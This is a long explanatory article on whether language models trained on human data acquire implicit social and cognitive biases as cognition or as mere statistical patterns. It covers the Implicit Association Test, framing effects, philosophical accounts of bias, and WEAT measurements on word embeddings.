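# Do AI Systems Trained on Human Data Acquire Implicit Human Biases as Cognition or Only as Statistics?

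## What are implicit bias, framing effects and training on human data?

Language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing. When researchers give them tests that psychologists designed for people, their answers often skew the same way people's do. A model may pair women's names with household words and men's names with office words, or be more likely to favour a treatment when the prompt gives its survival rate rather than its death rate. Some researchers think this shows that the models have something that works like a human bias. Others suspect that the models are copying patterns in their training text, or repeating the usual results of famous experiments described in it.

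### Explicit and implicit bias

An explicit bias is an attitude or stereotype that a person states when asked directly. An implicit bias is a tendency to treat or judge a social group differently that shows up on indirect tasks, whatever the person says.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) uses the running example of an imagined man called Frank, who believes that women and men are equally suited to careers outside the home. Frank may still distrust feedback from women at work, or hire a man over an equally qualified woman. He could also take a test in which he sorts words that appear on a screen one at a time. In one round, he presses the left key for anything female or related to family and the right key for anything male or related to careers. In another, "male" shares a key with "family", and "female" with "career". If Frank is like most people who take the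 test, he sorts faster and makes fewer mistakes with the first pairing, even though his belief in equality is the same in both rounds.

Definitions of implicit bias differ over how much people know about their own bias. Morehouse and Banaji (2024), in *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, define it as attitudes, stereotypes and identities that operate without full awareness or control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry assumes less, using the term for the judgements and behaviour that indirect tests detect. The second definition is easier to apply to language models, because researchers can score a model's answers without first settling whether it is aware of anything.

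An implicit bias can also concern liking or belief. Ratliff and Smith (2024), in *The Implicit Association Test*, distinguish implicit attitudes, or evaluations of a group, from implicit stereotypes, or beliefs about its members' traits. Frank's test measures a stereotype, so he might link women with family and still like women.

### How the Implicit Association Test works

Frank's sorting task is an Implicit Association Test, or IAT: a timed task from which researchers infer how strongly a person links two concepts. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced it with a pair of categories that hardly anyone feels awkward about, flowers and insects. Their test had five steps, which in one version ran as follows:

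1. The participant sorts names of flowers (rose, tulip) to the left key and names of insects (bee, wasp) to the right.
2. The participant sorts pleasant words (happy, peace) to the left and unpleasant words (rotten, ugly) to the right.
3. The two tasks alternate. Flowers and pleasant words now share the left key, insects and unpleasant words the right.
4. The participant relearns the first task with the sides swapped, insects left and flowers right.
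5. The tasks alternate again, but this time insects share a key with pleasant words.

If a person already links flowers with pleasantness, step 3 is easy because its pairing matches that link, and step 5 is hard because its pairing doesn't. On average, 32 psychology students were about 167 milliseconds slower with the mismatched pairing than with the matched one. They handled the matched pairing about as fast as a single sorting task, so almost all of the gap came from slowing on the mismatched one. Over this test and a similar one with musical instruments and weapons, the gap averaged 223 milliseconds when the matched pairing came first and 129 when it came second, so researchers have to vary the order across participants.

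The experiment that made the test famous used first names that students judged more typical of Black or of White Americans. On a questionnaire, 19 of 26 White students reported either no preference between the two groups or a preference for Black people. All but one of them were still faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words. Greenwald and colleagues noted that the students may have been faster because they knew the White names better, and psychologists still argue over what an IAT score measures.

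Raw milliseconds make a poor score, because people who are slow at everything show bigger gaps. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, compared many scoring rules on data from a public website and recommended one that they called D. By then a typical IAT had seven blocks, with a practice block of 20 trials and a test block of 40 for each combined task. The calculation discards responses slower than ten seconds, and drops anyone who answered in under 300 milliseconds on more than a tenth of the trials. It replaces the time for each wrong answer with that person's average for correct answers in the block, plus a penalty of 600 milliseconds. Then:

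$$D = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{M_6 - M_3}{S_{3,6}} + \frac{M_7 - M_4}{S_{4,7}}\right)$$

Here *M* is the person's average time in a numbered block. Blocks 3 and 4 are the practice and test blocks for the first pairing, and blocks 6 and 7 are the practice and test blocks for the second. *S* is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of that person's times across the two blocks being compared.

Suppose one person averages 700 milliseconds in the flower-and-pleasant blocks and 850 in the insect-and-pleasant blocks, with a standard deviation of 300. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives a score of 150/300, or 0.5. If a second person takes exactly twice as long over everything, the gap doubles to 300 milliseconds and the standard deviation to 600, so the score is still 0.5. In the website data, scores under the older rules correlated with people's overall slowness at between 0.16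 and 0.30, while the correlation for D with the 600-millisecond penalty was close to zero.

D always compares two categories, so a positive score could come from liking flowers or from disliking insects. It is also calculated from reaction times, and a chat model has none of the relevant kind. Researchers who adapt the test for language models therefore score something else. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026), for example, examines which words a model assigns to which group. This keeps the logic of the IAT but drops the speed measure, which was psychologists' reason for thinking they were seeing something automatic.

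### Cognitive bias and the framing effect

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a standard of good reasoning, and it need not involve social groups. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives the example of preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", though the two figures are equivalent. This is a framing effect, a change of choice caused by describing the same outcomes in different words.

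In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the classic demonstration of framing effects, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read the programmes described in terms of lives saved, and a separate group of 155 read them described in terms of deaths.

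| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people live: 72% chose it | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that none do: 28% |
| Lives lost | 400 people die: 22% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do: 78% |

The two rows offer the same choice, because if 200 of 600 people live, 400 die. But the share choosing the certain option fell from 72% to 22%. Either option can be rational on its own, and each saves 200 lives on average. The error is switching between them, since a preference between two outcomes shouldn't depend on whether the question states how many people live or how many die. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

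Their explanation was prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each further life saved adds a little less value than the one before, and each further death adds a little less pain. A square root can illustrate this. Saving 200 lives for certain is worth √200, about 14, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, about 8, so people prefer the certain option. For deaths, the pain of losing 400 lives for certain is √400, or 20, while that of a two-in-three chance of losing 600 is two thirds of √600, about 16, so people prefer the gamble. The wording changes the choice by setting the reference point, which is everyone dying when the options are described as lives saved and everyone living when they are described as deaths. In the full theory, people also underweight moderate and high probabilities, which strengthens both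 preferences.

The human framing effect can disappear when people see the combined outcomes of their choices, and this limit will matter for machines. In another problem in the same article, 150 people made two choices side by side, one between a sure gain and a gamble and one between a sure loss and a gamble. Most (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. The opposite choices give a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, which is better on both counts. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined totals to another 86 people, all of them chose the better option.

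### How models learn from human data

Modern language models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that nobody writes the model's rules by hand. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, known as weights, so that the model does better.

A language model is trained to predict text. The training program feeds it a passage up to some point, and the model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The program then calculates a penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. The program adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats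 the process over an enormous body of text.

If people write "The nurse picked up her bag" more often than "The nurse picked up his bag", a model lowers its average penalty by giving "her" a higher probability than "his" after "The nurse picked up". The penalty is calculated the same way whether the pattern comes from grammar, facts about who works as a nurse, or a stereotype. Training therefore favors learning any pattern that helps predict the next word, including patterns in how people judge badly.

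This first and longest stage is pretraining. After pretraining alone, a model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions if similar pages usually continue that way. Post-training turns it into an assistant through further training on instructions, example answers and ratings. The example answers often come from people too, as Itzhak and colleagues note, so human habits of judgement could also enter the model at this stage. Developers also try to remove biases during post-training. According to Apsel and Jones, many train their models to avoid overtly prejudiced statements, which mostly addresses explicit bias.

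Many recent systems also have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Some models have a setting that turns it on and off, and with others a user can get much the same effect by asking the model to think step by step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts post-training and extra computation at the time of use among the main sources of improvement since January 2025. Psychologists have long contrasted automatic responses with controlled ones. Comparing a model's immediate answers to automatic responses, and its reasoning mode to controlled ones, is only an analogy until experiments support it.

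Vision-language models also learn from images, typically paired with captions that people wrote. In one common method, one network turns the image into a list of numbers and another does the same for the caption. Training makes the two lists more similar when the image and caption belong together and less similar when they don't. Another method feeds the image's numbers into a language model, which learns to predict the caption word by word. With either method, the model learns from what people chose to photograph and what they chose to mention. If captions call a woman in a white coat a nurse more often than they do a man in the same coat, the model can learn that pattern too.

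### Repeating a pattern and having a bias

A model trained on human data can reproduce human answers even if nothing in it works the way the bias works in a person. Suppose a model chooses the certain option when the disease problem is worded in terms of lives saved, and the gamble when it is worded in terms of deaths. The problem was published in 1981, so the model may have learned the expected answers along with the question. Researchers call this contamination, meaning that the training data contains a test, or descriptions of it and its usual result. The model may instead have learned a looser pattern in the text, in which talk of saving people tends to come before a cautious choice. Or training may have produced something inside the network that represents outcomes as gains and losses relative to a reference point, much as Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people do.

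Itzhak and colleagues distinguish observed bias, which shows in a model's answers, from latent bias, the internal pattern, acquired in pretraining, that they suppose lies behind it. A latent pattern could still be little more than a record of which words tend to occur together. But learning from statistics does not rule out cognition, since some psychologists think people pick up their implicit biases from regularities in what they see and hear.

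AI systems trained on human data may acquire human biases as working parts of how they judge, or only as regularities in what they write. Both possibilities predict the same answer to the original disease problem, but their predictions differ when the situation is new. A mechanism like the human one should carry over to an unfamiliar story about, say, flooded farmland with different numbers, whereas a memorised answer should not. The mechanism's effect should also shift when the reference point shifts, and weaken when the prompt sets the combined outcomes side by side. With social bias, a stored link between particular names and particular words is little help in predicting how a model would rate a job applicant whose sex emerges only from a detail in the application. If the model has a bias that works like Frank's, the rating should drop in that case too.

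## What would make a model's bias cognitive rather than merely statistical?

If a model marks down a job applicant because a detail in the application suggests she is a woman, something in the model produces a biased judgement. It is harder to say whether that something counts as cognition, partly because philosophers disagree about what a bias is, even in people.

### Bias as a step from open evidence to a definite answer

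In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson (2024) imagines a woman called Mary who is rejected by three graduate programmes in mathematics. Mr T rejects her because he thinks women are naturally worse at abstract thought, a view he has defended in books. Ms O believes in equality, but Mary seems less suitable to her, for reasons she never states and that wouldn't hold up if she did. The third rejection comes from MatGPT, a program trained on records of which past students went on to successful careers in mathematics.

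Mr T has a belief about women, and Ms O perhaps has an automatic association. MatGPT may have neither, only a measure of how closely Mary resembles past successes, most of whom were men. Yet all three get from "Mary is a woman" to "Mary is unsuited to mathematics". On Johnson's functional account, that shared step is the bias. The account defines a bias as whatever systematically takes a system from inconclusive evidence to one definite answer, regardless of the mechanism. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. A clock, for example, can run on a spring or a quartz crystal.

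Johnson's main example of bias comes from vision. The image on the retina is flat, so a shaded disc could be a bump lit from above, a dent lit from below, or a flat patch of ink. People see a bump because their visual system assumes that light comes from above, which it usually does. Johnson considers this assumption a useful bias. Machine learning has a similar idea, which Johnson traces to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, that a learning program can't generalize to new cases without some assumptions beyond its data. On this view, every system that learns from limited evidence has biases, and whether a particular bias is harmful is a separate question.

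### A stereotype stored nowhere

A program can have a social bias although nothing in it states a stereotype. Johnson, in *Algorithmic Bias*, shows this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by finding the most similar past cases and letting them vote. The program in the example sorts people into "good with computers" and "bad with computers" from their age alone. Suppose it holds these twelve invented records:

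| Label | Ages |
|---|---|
| Good with computers | 19, 23, 27, 31, 38, 66 |
| Bad with computers | 45, 63, 69, 71, 74, 79 |

Now suppose the program is given a woman of 70. It calculates the gap between her age and each age on record, then picks the five people with the smallest gaps, who are 69, 71, 66, 74 and 63. Four of the five are bad with computers, so the program labels her bad with computers too.

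The same steps classify everyone aged 51 or over as bad with computers and everyone aged 49 or under as good. At exactly 50, two records tie for the fifth vote. The program behaves as if it contained the rule "people over 50 are bad with computers", but its code contains no such rule, only twelve records, a subtraction and a vote. Johnson calls this kind of bias truly implicit.

The records could have become lopsided in several ways. Someone may have collected them at a library on a day when teenagers were teaching social media to care home residents. The person who labelled them may have assumed that older people were bad with computers. Or the records could be accurate, because society has left older people with less skill with computers. Johnson thinks this last possibility explains many real cases, in which nobody made a mistake in gathering the data.

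Johnson then argues that a person's bias could work the same way. One colleague helps Jan join a Zoom interview, explaining that Jan is elderly and that elderly people are bad with computers. Another colleague also helps, but she sincerely reports that elderly people are as good with computers as anyone, and she can't explain why she stepped in. An unconscious belief could explain her behaviour, but Johnson argues that her mind could instead be doing something like the nearest-neighbour vote over the older people she has met, with no stereotype involved, conscious or unconscious. *Varieties of Bias* compares this to a chess player who is surprised when an opponent complains that the player always brings the queen out early, because the player chose every move consciously but never thought about the pattern.

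That argument is about what is possible and doesn't establish that human minds work this way. But if they could, the lack of a stored stereotype in a machine is no reason to deny that its bias is like ours.

### The proxy problem

Deleting age from the records wouldn't remove the program's bias, because the program could do nearly as well with anything that tends to go with age. Johnson's example is trust in Fox News, whose viewers had a median age of 65. An attribute that stands in for another in this way is called a proxy. Similarly, a lender's program without access to race can use postcodes, since many American neighbourhoods are racially homogeneous. Training pushes a program towards whatever predicts the label best, and once the programmer rules out the sensitive attribute, its proxies are the best predictors left. Johnson calls this the proxy problem.

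People can rely on proxies too. Another of Jan's colleagues might conclude that she is bad with computers because she trusts Fox News, without thinking about her age. *Varieties of Bias* adds a fourth evaluator of Mary's application, Dr R, who hides all information about gender and looks only at standardised test scores. Johnson argues that even if Dr R is scrupulous, this method may still amount to a gender bias if women score lower because they have had less access to test preparation.

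Avoiding proxies means losing predictive information. A philosophy department that wants to hire fairly might remove names from applications and judge candidates by their publications. But Johnson cites a count in which women wrote 14 to 16% of the papers in philosophy journals while making up about 25% of philosophy faculty, so judging by publications also disadvantages women. If the department ignores publications, it loses a fairly good predictor of academic success as universities now measure it. Johnson concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution, because the standard of accuracy comes from a society shaped by discrimination.

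Proxies also complicate the case where only a detail reveals a job applicant's sex. A model might infer from the detail that she is a woman and rate her lower for it. Or it might associate the detail itself with weaker candidates, without representing women in general. Her rating falls either way, so an experimenter would need to test many unrelated details, or look inside the model, to tell which is happening.

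### Biased data and biased algorithms

In all these examples the bias starts in the data. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, objects that Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias* therefore sidesteps the disputed question of whether algorithms themselves can be biased. Stinson defines an algorithm as a set of rules for a particular task, and one of the examples is alphabetical order. In US census data from 2000, 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of those who identified as White. Toronto-area school boards used alphabetical order to assign pupils to online classes in 2020, and then couldn't hire teachers fast enough. Pupils whose names began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. The list of names contained no errors, so correcting the data would not have prevented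 the delay.

Stinson's point also applies to the twelve-record program. When the program uses the five nearest records, it labels a 67-year-old man bad with computers by four to one. If the programmer has it use only the nearest record, which is the 66-year-old who is good with computers, it labels the man good. The data are the same in both cases, so the label depends on how many records the programmer chooses to use.

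This objection shows a gap in the earlier article more than it refutes the functional account, which allows a bias to come from any source. *Varieties of Bias* does list rules written by biased engineers as a source, alongside bad data collection and unjust social patterns, though it treats the social patterns as probably the most persistent. The objection matters for language models because a skewed answer might come from how developers built or trained the model rather than from anything people wrote.

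### Bias as departure from a norm

In *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot*, Thomas Kelly, Johnson's main rival here, proposes that typical cases of bias involve systematic departures from genuine norms, meaning standards that actually apply to how someone should think or act. One such norm is to believe what the evidence supports. If Mr T ignores Mary's excellent grades, he departs from this norm systematically, because he would do the same to other women. A referee who gets calls wrong at random isn't biased, because the errors aren't systematic. The account also explains why people who accuse each other of bias rarely settle the matter, since each judges the other by norms the other may not accept.

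However, some systematic errors don't seem to be biases. Johnson gives the example of always mispronouncing "Gödel" as "girdle". *Bias*, a critical review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a hypothetical basketball referee who always penalises the attacker for a certain kind of collision when the rules put the defender at fault. The referee makes this mistake equally often for both teams, which looks like incompetence rather than bias. Kelly answers such cases by saying that the account sharpens the everyday concept for use in theory and needn't match ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer replies that someone who keeps making the same error in logic would also count as biased under this account, and that this case isn't marginal.

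Johnson's account has the opposite difficulty, since it easily accommodates useful biases but needs an extra theory to explain what makes the bad ones bad. It also assumes that the evidence leaves the question open, and Johnson grants that some well-known errors don't fit this assumption well. People with confirmation bias, for instance, hold on to a view even when the evidence clearly counts against it. Kelly argues in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), a reply to Johnson and two other critics, that many standard examples of bias are not best understood as cases where the evidence leaves a question open.

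The framing effect partly supports both Johnson's account and Kelly's. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, the facts leave the choice open and people choose differently depending on the wording, much as Johnson would expect. But calling that change an error requires a norm. Cognitive bias, defined by a standard of good reasoning, fits Kelly's account, while implicit bias, defined by what shows on indirect tasks, is closer to Johnson's.

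Kelly's account is hard to apply to a language model because it's unclear which norm the model should meet. If most people choose the certain option when they read about lives saved, a model that has only been pretrained does its task correctly by predicting that choice. But if a hospital uses the model to advise patients, the same answer violates the norm that advice shouldn't depend on wording. So whether the model is biased can't be determined from its weights alone, because it depends partly on what people use the model for. Johnson lists the norms that govern artificial systems among the open questions for philosophers.

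### The argument that models only complete patterns

Many sceptics would say that this gives language models too much credit. On the deflationary view, a biased answer needs no explanation beyond the fact that a model continues text in likely ways and the text is full of human bias. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines this argument and a related one, that models fail on slight variations of tasks they seem to have mastered and so never had the underlying ability.

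They reply that the first argument works only if the explanation from training competes with the psychological one, so that accepting the former means giving up the latter, and is also the better explanation. Its defenders rarely show either. To illustrate that two explanations need not compete, they point out that a person's choice can be explained in terms of neurons and in terms of beliefs, and most people accept both. Predicting the next word is also not a single mindless task, since predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is arithmetic. The same reasoning extends to bias, because one way to predict what people with a certain bias will write is to develop something that works like the bias.

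The deflationary explanation is simpler, but it fits anything a model might do and so predicts nothing. The claim that a model matches surface patterns does predict that its performance will drop when the surface changes. But that is a separate hypothesis, and how the model was trained doesn't settle whether it is true. Grzankowski and colleagues do accept that debunking sometimes works. For example, training text contains many descriptions of feelings, which plausibly explains in full why a model can report feelings of its own.

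Some people answer the argument that models' failures show they can't reason by pointing to similar human failures. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although the man in the story was Noah. Early and smaller language models often did the same. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on his son because "that boy is my son"; the expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. This error resembles the one people make about Moses, in which a familiar question triggers its usual answer too quickly. One user took the models' error as proof of "pure regurgitation", but nobody concludes from the Moses question that people can't reason.

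So human-like errors don't by themselves count as evidence against a model having a mind, nor do they count as evidence for it, since a simple list of typical human answers would reproduce them all. Grzankowski and colleagues call their examples only suggestive, but their argument does show that we can't settle the question without empirical evidence, just by saying that a model "only completes patterns".

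### How much of the contrast is left

The functional account largely removes the contrast between cognitive and statistical bias. MatGPT's statistical process does the same job as Ms O's bias, which might itself be a statistical process. A statistical process is then one way of having a bias, and it may be how people have biases too.

But Johnson doesn't think that matching inputs and outputs make two biases alike in every respect. A program and a judge might both rate a defendant as likely to reoffend through quite different reasoning, and anyone who assumes their reasoning is the same could badly misunderstand the program. People who ask whether a model's bias is cognitive might mean at least three stronger things.

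People who call a model's bias cognitive may mean that an internal state representing something like "women are worse at mathematics" causes the biased answers. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss a similar, lean account of belief, on which a belief is an internal state that has content and plays the causal role of a belief. The account doesn't require consciousness. The twelve-record program doesn't seem to have a belief in this sense, because no part of it represents the stereotype.

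People who call a bias cognitive may mean that it involves a theory of why a group is the way it is. Johnson (2024), in *The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias*, contrasts two ways of getting from "he is a man" to "he is dangerous". In perception, being male may simply raise the estimated probability of danger, whereas in thought, a person may assume that men share a hidden nature that makes them dangerous. Children seem to reason about gender in the second way. In a study by Taylor and colleagues that Johnson describes, 5- to 10-year-olds heard about a baby boy who grows up on an island of women and girls, or a baby girl who grows up among men and boys. The children still reliably predicted that the baby would grow up to behave in ways stereotypical of its sex, such as a boy wanting to play with toy trucks rather than tea sets.

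Calling a bias cognitive may also mean something even more demanding. Johnson grants that feeling might be essential to human bias, in which case a machine without feelings couldn't have it, and that moral responsibility might be another reason to distinguish human bias from machine bias. Experiments on language models can address the reading about internal states and, to some extent, the one about theories, but they can show very little about feeling or responsibility.

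### Five tests

The five tests below are this reference's own way of ordering the evidence, and not a standard list from the literature.

1. Do indirect measures diverge from direct ones? If a model rejects a stereotype when asked and still acts on it, it resembles Ms O more than Mr T, and it meets the definition of an implicit bias. That doesn't show that the bias works as it does in people. Post-training against prejudiced statements could produce the same split, by changing what a model says about a group and leaving its other habits alone. If the two measures agree that there is a bias, the bias is explicit, and it could still be as cognitive as Mr T's.

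2. Does the bias carry over to content that the model cannot have memorised? Success here rules out simple recall of a famous question and its answer. It doesn't rule out a looser pattern in the wording, and Grzankowski and colleagues note that nobody has a clear rule for how new a question must be, since changing only the names in a story may not be enough. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, use a similar logic when they check whether models can carry a researcher's way of thinking into a topic that is new to that researcher. Failure points towards memory, but one failure isn't decisive. Models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks and not letter by letter, which is closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning.

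3. Does the bias rise and fall under the conditions that move it in people? Johnson supplies a reason to care about this. Two biases with the same inputs and outputs can respond to different remedies: argument may weaken one that rests on a theory, while one that rests on statistical regularities may need exposure to people who don't fit the stereotype. If a model's bias moves with the human one across several conditions, that is evidence of a similar process, and stronger evidence than any single matching answer. It isn't proof, because psychologists have published the effects of these conditions too, and a model may have read about them. If the bias doesn't move, the mechanism probably differs from the human one. On the functional account it would be a bias all the same.

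4. Does the bias come from human data? Researchers can change the training data and see whether the bias changes with them. If it does, they have found its source, which tells them little about its nature, since the twelve-record program also gets its bias from its records. If the bias stays, Stinson's point applies and they should look at how developers designed and trained the model. Such a bias wouldn't be human in origin, but it could still be cognitive. Evolution probably built the assumption that light comes from above into human vision, and nobody thinks it any less psychological for that.

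5. Does an identifiable internal state cause the bias? Here researchers look for a pattern of activity inside the network, alter it, and check whether the biased answers change. This is the most direct evidence for the reading on which a bias is an internal state with a content and a causal role. Even so, the state might represent something broader or narrower than the experimenters think, and finding it wouldn't show that people have anything similar. When a search fails, the bias may be truly implicit, with no single state to find, or the tools may have missed it.

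The twelve-record program helps show how much passing each test proves. It can't take the first test, because it has no way to state an opinion. It passes the second, because it labels a 70-year-old despite having no record of anyone that age. It meets half of the third test's requirements. If the programmer adds three people aged 68, 70 and 72 who are good with computers, the vote on the 70-year-old becomes three to two in her favour, much as meeting people who don't fit a stereotype might change a person's snap judgement. But no argument would change the program's output. It passes the fourth test if people supplied the records, and fails the fifth because it contains no stereotype to find. A language model that passed only the second and fourth tests would therefore have shown no ability beyond what subtraction and a vote can achieve.

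## Do models trained on text and images reproduce human associations?

Word embeddings were among the first systems in which researchers found human-like social associations, and their arithmetic is simple enough to follow in full. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, learned so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Because an embedding can't state an opinion or follow an instruction, researchers can only measure which lists are similar and compare the pattern with psychologists' findings about people.

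### How neighbouring words become similar numbers

GloVe, a widely used program for making embeddings, begins by counting how often each word in a body of text occurs within a few words of every other word. It then gives every word two lists of numbers, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words, and adjusts all the lists until they predict the counts as well as possible. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, give the quantity that training makes as small as it can:

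$$\sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\,\left(w_i \cdot u_j + b_i + c_j - \log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

Here *X* is the number of times word *j* occurs near word *i*, *w* is the list for word *i*, and *u* is the neighbour list for word *j*. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The terms *b* and *c* are each one extra number per word, and *f* gives common pairs more weight than rare ones.

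Suppose "tea" and "coffee" both often occur near "cup" and "drink" and rarely near "engine". Training must then give their lists similar products with the lists for those neighbours, and the easiest way to do this is to make the two lists similar. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two lists by their cosine, which is the product described above divided by the lengths of both lists. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and -1 when they point in opposite directions.

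An embedding can therefore place two words close together even if they don't appear together in text. *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) notes that "road" and "street" almost never occur within a few words of each other, although they mean nearly the same thing. Their embeddings are close because similar words appear around them.

The link between two words can be even more indirect. Schlechtweg, Oguz and Schulte im Walde (2019), in *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling*, give the example of "party" and "government" in a collection of British text. The two nouns share few neighbours, because the text often mentions the Communist Party and the British government but rarely a communist government. But "communist" and "British" are alike, since both occur before words such as "authorities". To test whether embeddings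 pick up such links, they generated artificial text in which some words shared no neighbours but had neighbours that shared neighbours. Skip-gram, a method used by the embedding program word2vec, gave those words practically identical lists of numbers, with an average cosine distance of 0.0, against 0.79 for words with no link at all. A simpler method based on weighted counts treated both groups as completely unrelated.

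An embedding might place "woman" near "family" because the two words often occur in the same sentence, because both occur near "children", or because their neighbours resemble each other. It could therefore hold a stereotype that no sentence in its training text states. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, point out that one can't tell from the finished numbers which of these causes produced an association.

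### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the IAT to embeddings, with closeness taking the place of reaction time. Their Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, needs two sets of target words, such as science words and arts words, and two sets of attribute words, such as male terms and female terms. For each target word *w*, it calculates the average cosine with the words in attribute set *A* and subtracts the average cosine with the words in set *B*:

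$$s(w, A, B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

A positive *s* means that the word lies closer to set *A*. The effect size then compares the two target sets, *X* and *Y*:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x, A, B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y, A, B)}{\operatorname{SD}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}$$

Take an invented case with only four target words, where *A* is the male terms and *B* the female terms. "Physics" has an *s* of 0.10 and "chemistry" 0.14, while "poetry" has -0.06 and "dance" -0.02. The science words average 0.12 and the arts words -0.04, so the difference is 0.16. The standard deviation of all four values is about 0.095, and 0.16 divided by 0.095 gives an effect size of about 1.68. (This uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the squared deviations by three. Dividing by four instead gives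 1.94.)

A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the score. It pools the target words, divides them into two equal sets in every possible way or in many random ways, and calculates the difference each time. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a larger difference than the real one. Four words divide in only six ways, so the real division has a one-in-six chance of giving the largest difference by luck, and no result from lists this short is convincing. Two sets of eight words divide in 12,870 ways.

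An embedding's effect size of 1.68 and people's average of 1.35 on an IAT don't measure the same thing, so the higher number doesn't show that the embedding is more biased. The human figure depends on how much response times vary, and the WEAT figure on how much *s* varies across the target words. If every *s* in the example were ten times smaller, the standard deviation would shrink tenfold too and the effect size would still be 1.68. A high score therefore means that the two sets of words separate cleanly, even if the gap between them is tiny. The score also has a ceiling, about 2 for long lists and 1.73 for the four-word example. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the sizes. They add that the text comes from an uncontrolled mix of writers, so a WEAT score is at best like an average over all of them and can't show how much they differ.

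### Every bias they looked for

Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on a ready-made GloVe embedding, which kept them from tuning it towards the result they expected. The embedding had been trained on about 840 billion words of web pages from Common Crawl, and it represented each of 2.2 million distinct words as a list of 300 numbers. They chose IATs about widespread attitudes and reused the psychologists' word lists. They then repeated all the tests with a word2vec embedding trained on about 100 billion words of Google News.

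| Association | People tested | Human effect | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 32 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 32 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| White names pleasant, Black names unpleasant | 26 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Male names career, female names family | 39,000 | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Maths male, arts female | 28,000 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
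| Science male, arts female | 91 | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental illness temporary, physical illness permanent | 135 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young names pleasant, old names unpleasant | 43,000 | 1.42 | 1.21 | -0.08 |

All eight human findings reappeared in the GloVe embedding. It reflected people's feelings about flowers and wasps even though it was built only from text. In a 2004 field experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent American employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names, and those with White names were 50% more likely to lead to an interview offer. In the embedding, the White names from that experiment were also closer to pleasant words than the Black names were, with an effect size of 1.50 on one list of pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 on another.

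The human and model results agree in the direction of the effects but not in their size. The career and family test gave the smallest effect in people and the largest in GloVe. In the word2vec embedding, the race effect shrank by more than half and the age effect vanished. Caliskan and colleagues attribute this to the much smaller Google News text, in which the less common words on the lists, especially names, occur too seldom for reliable counts. They had already dropped some Black names from the GloVe tests for the same reason, along with an equal number of White names chosen at random.

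### Stereotypes and facts look alike

Some of the associations in word embeddings reflect real patterns in the world. Caliskan and colleagues measured how much closer each of 50 occupation words lay to female words than to male ones. The results had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation, according to American labour statistics for 2015. For first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jamie, the correlation with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census was 0.84.

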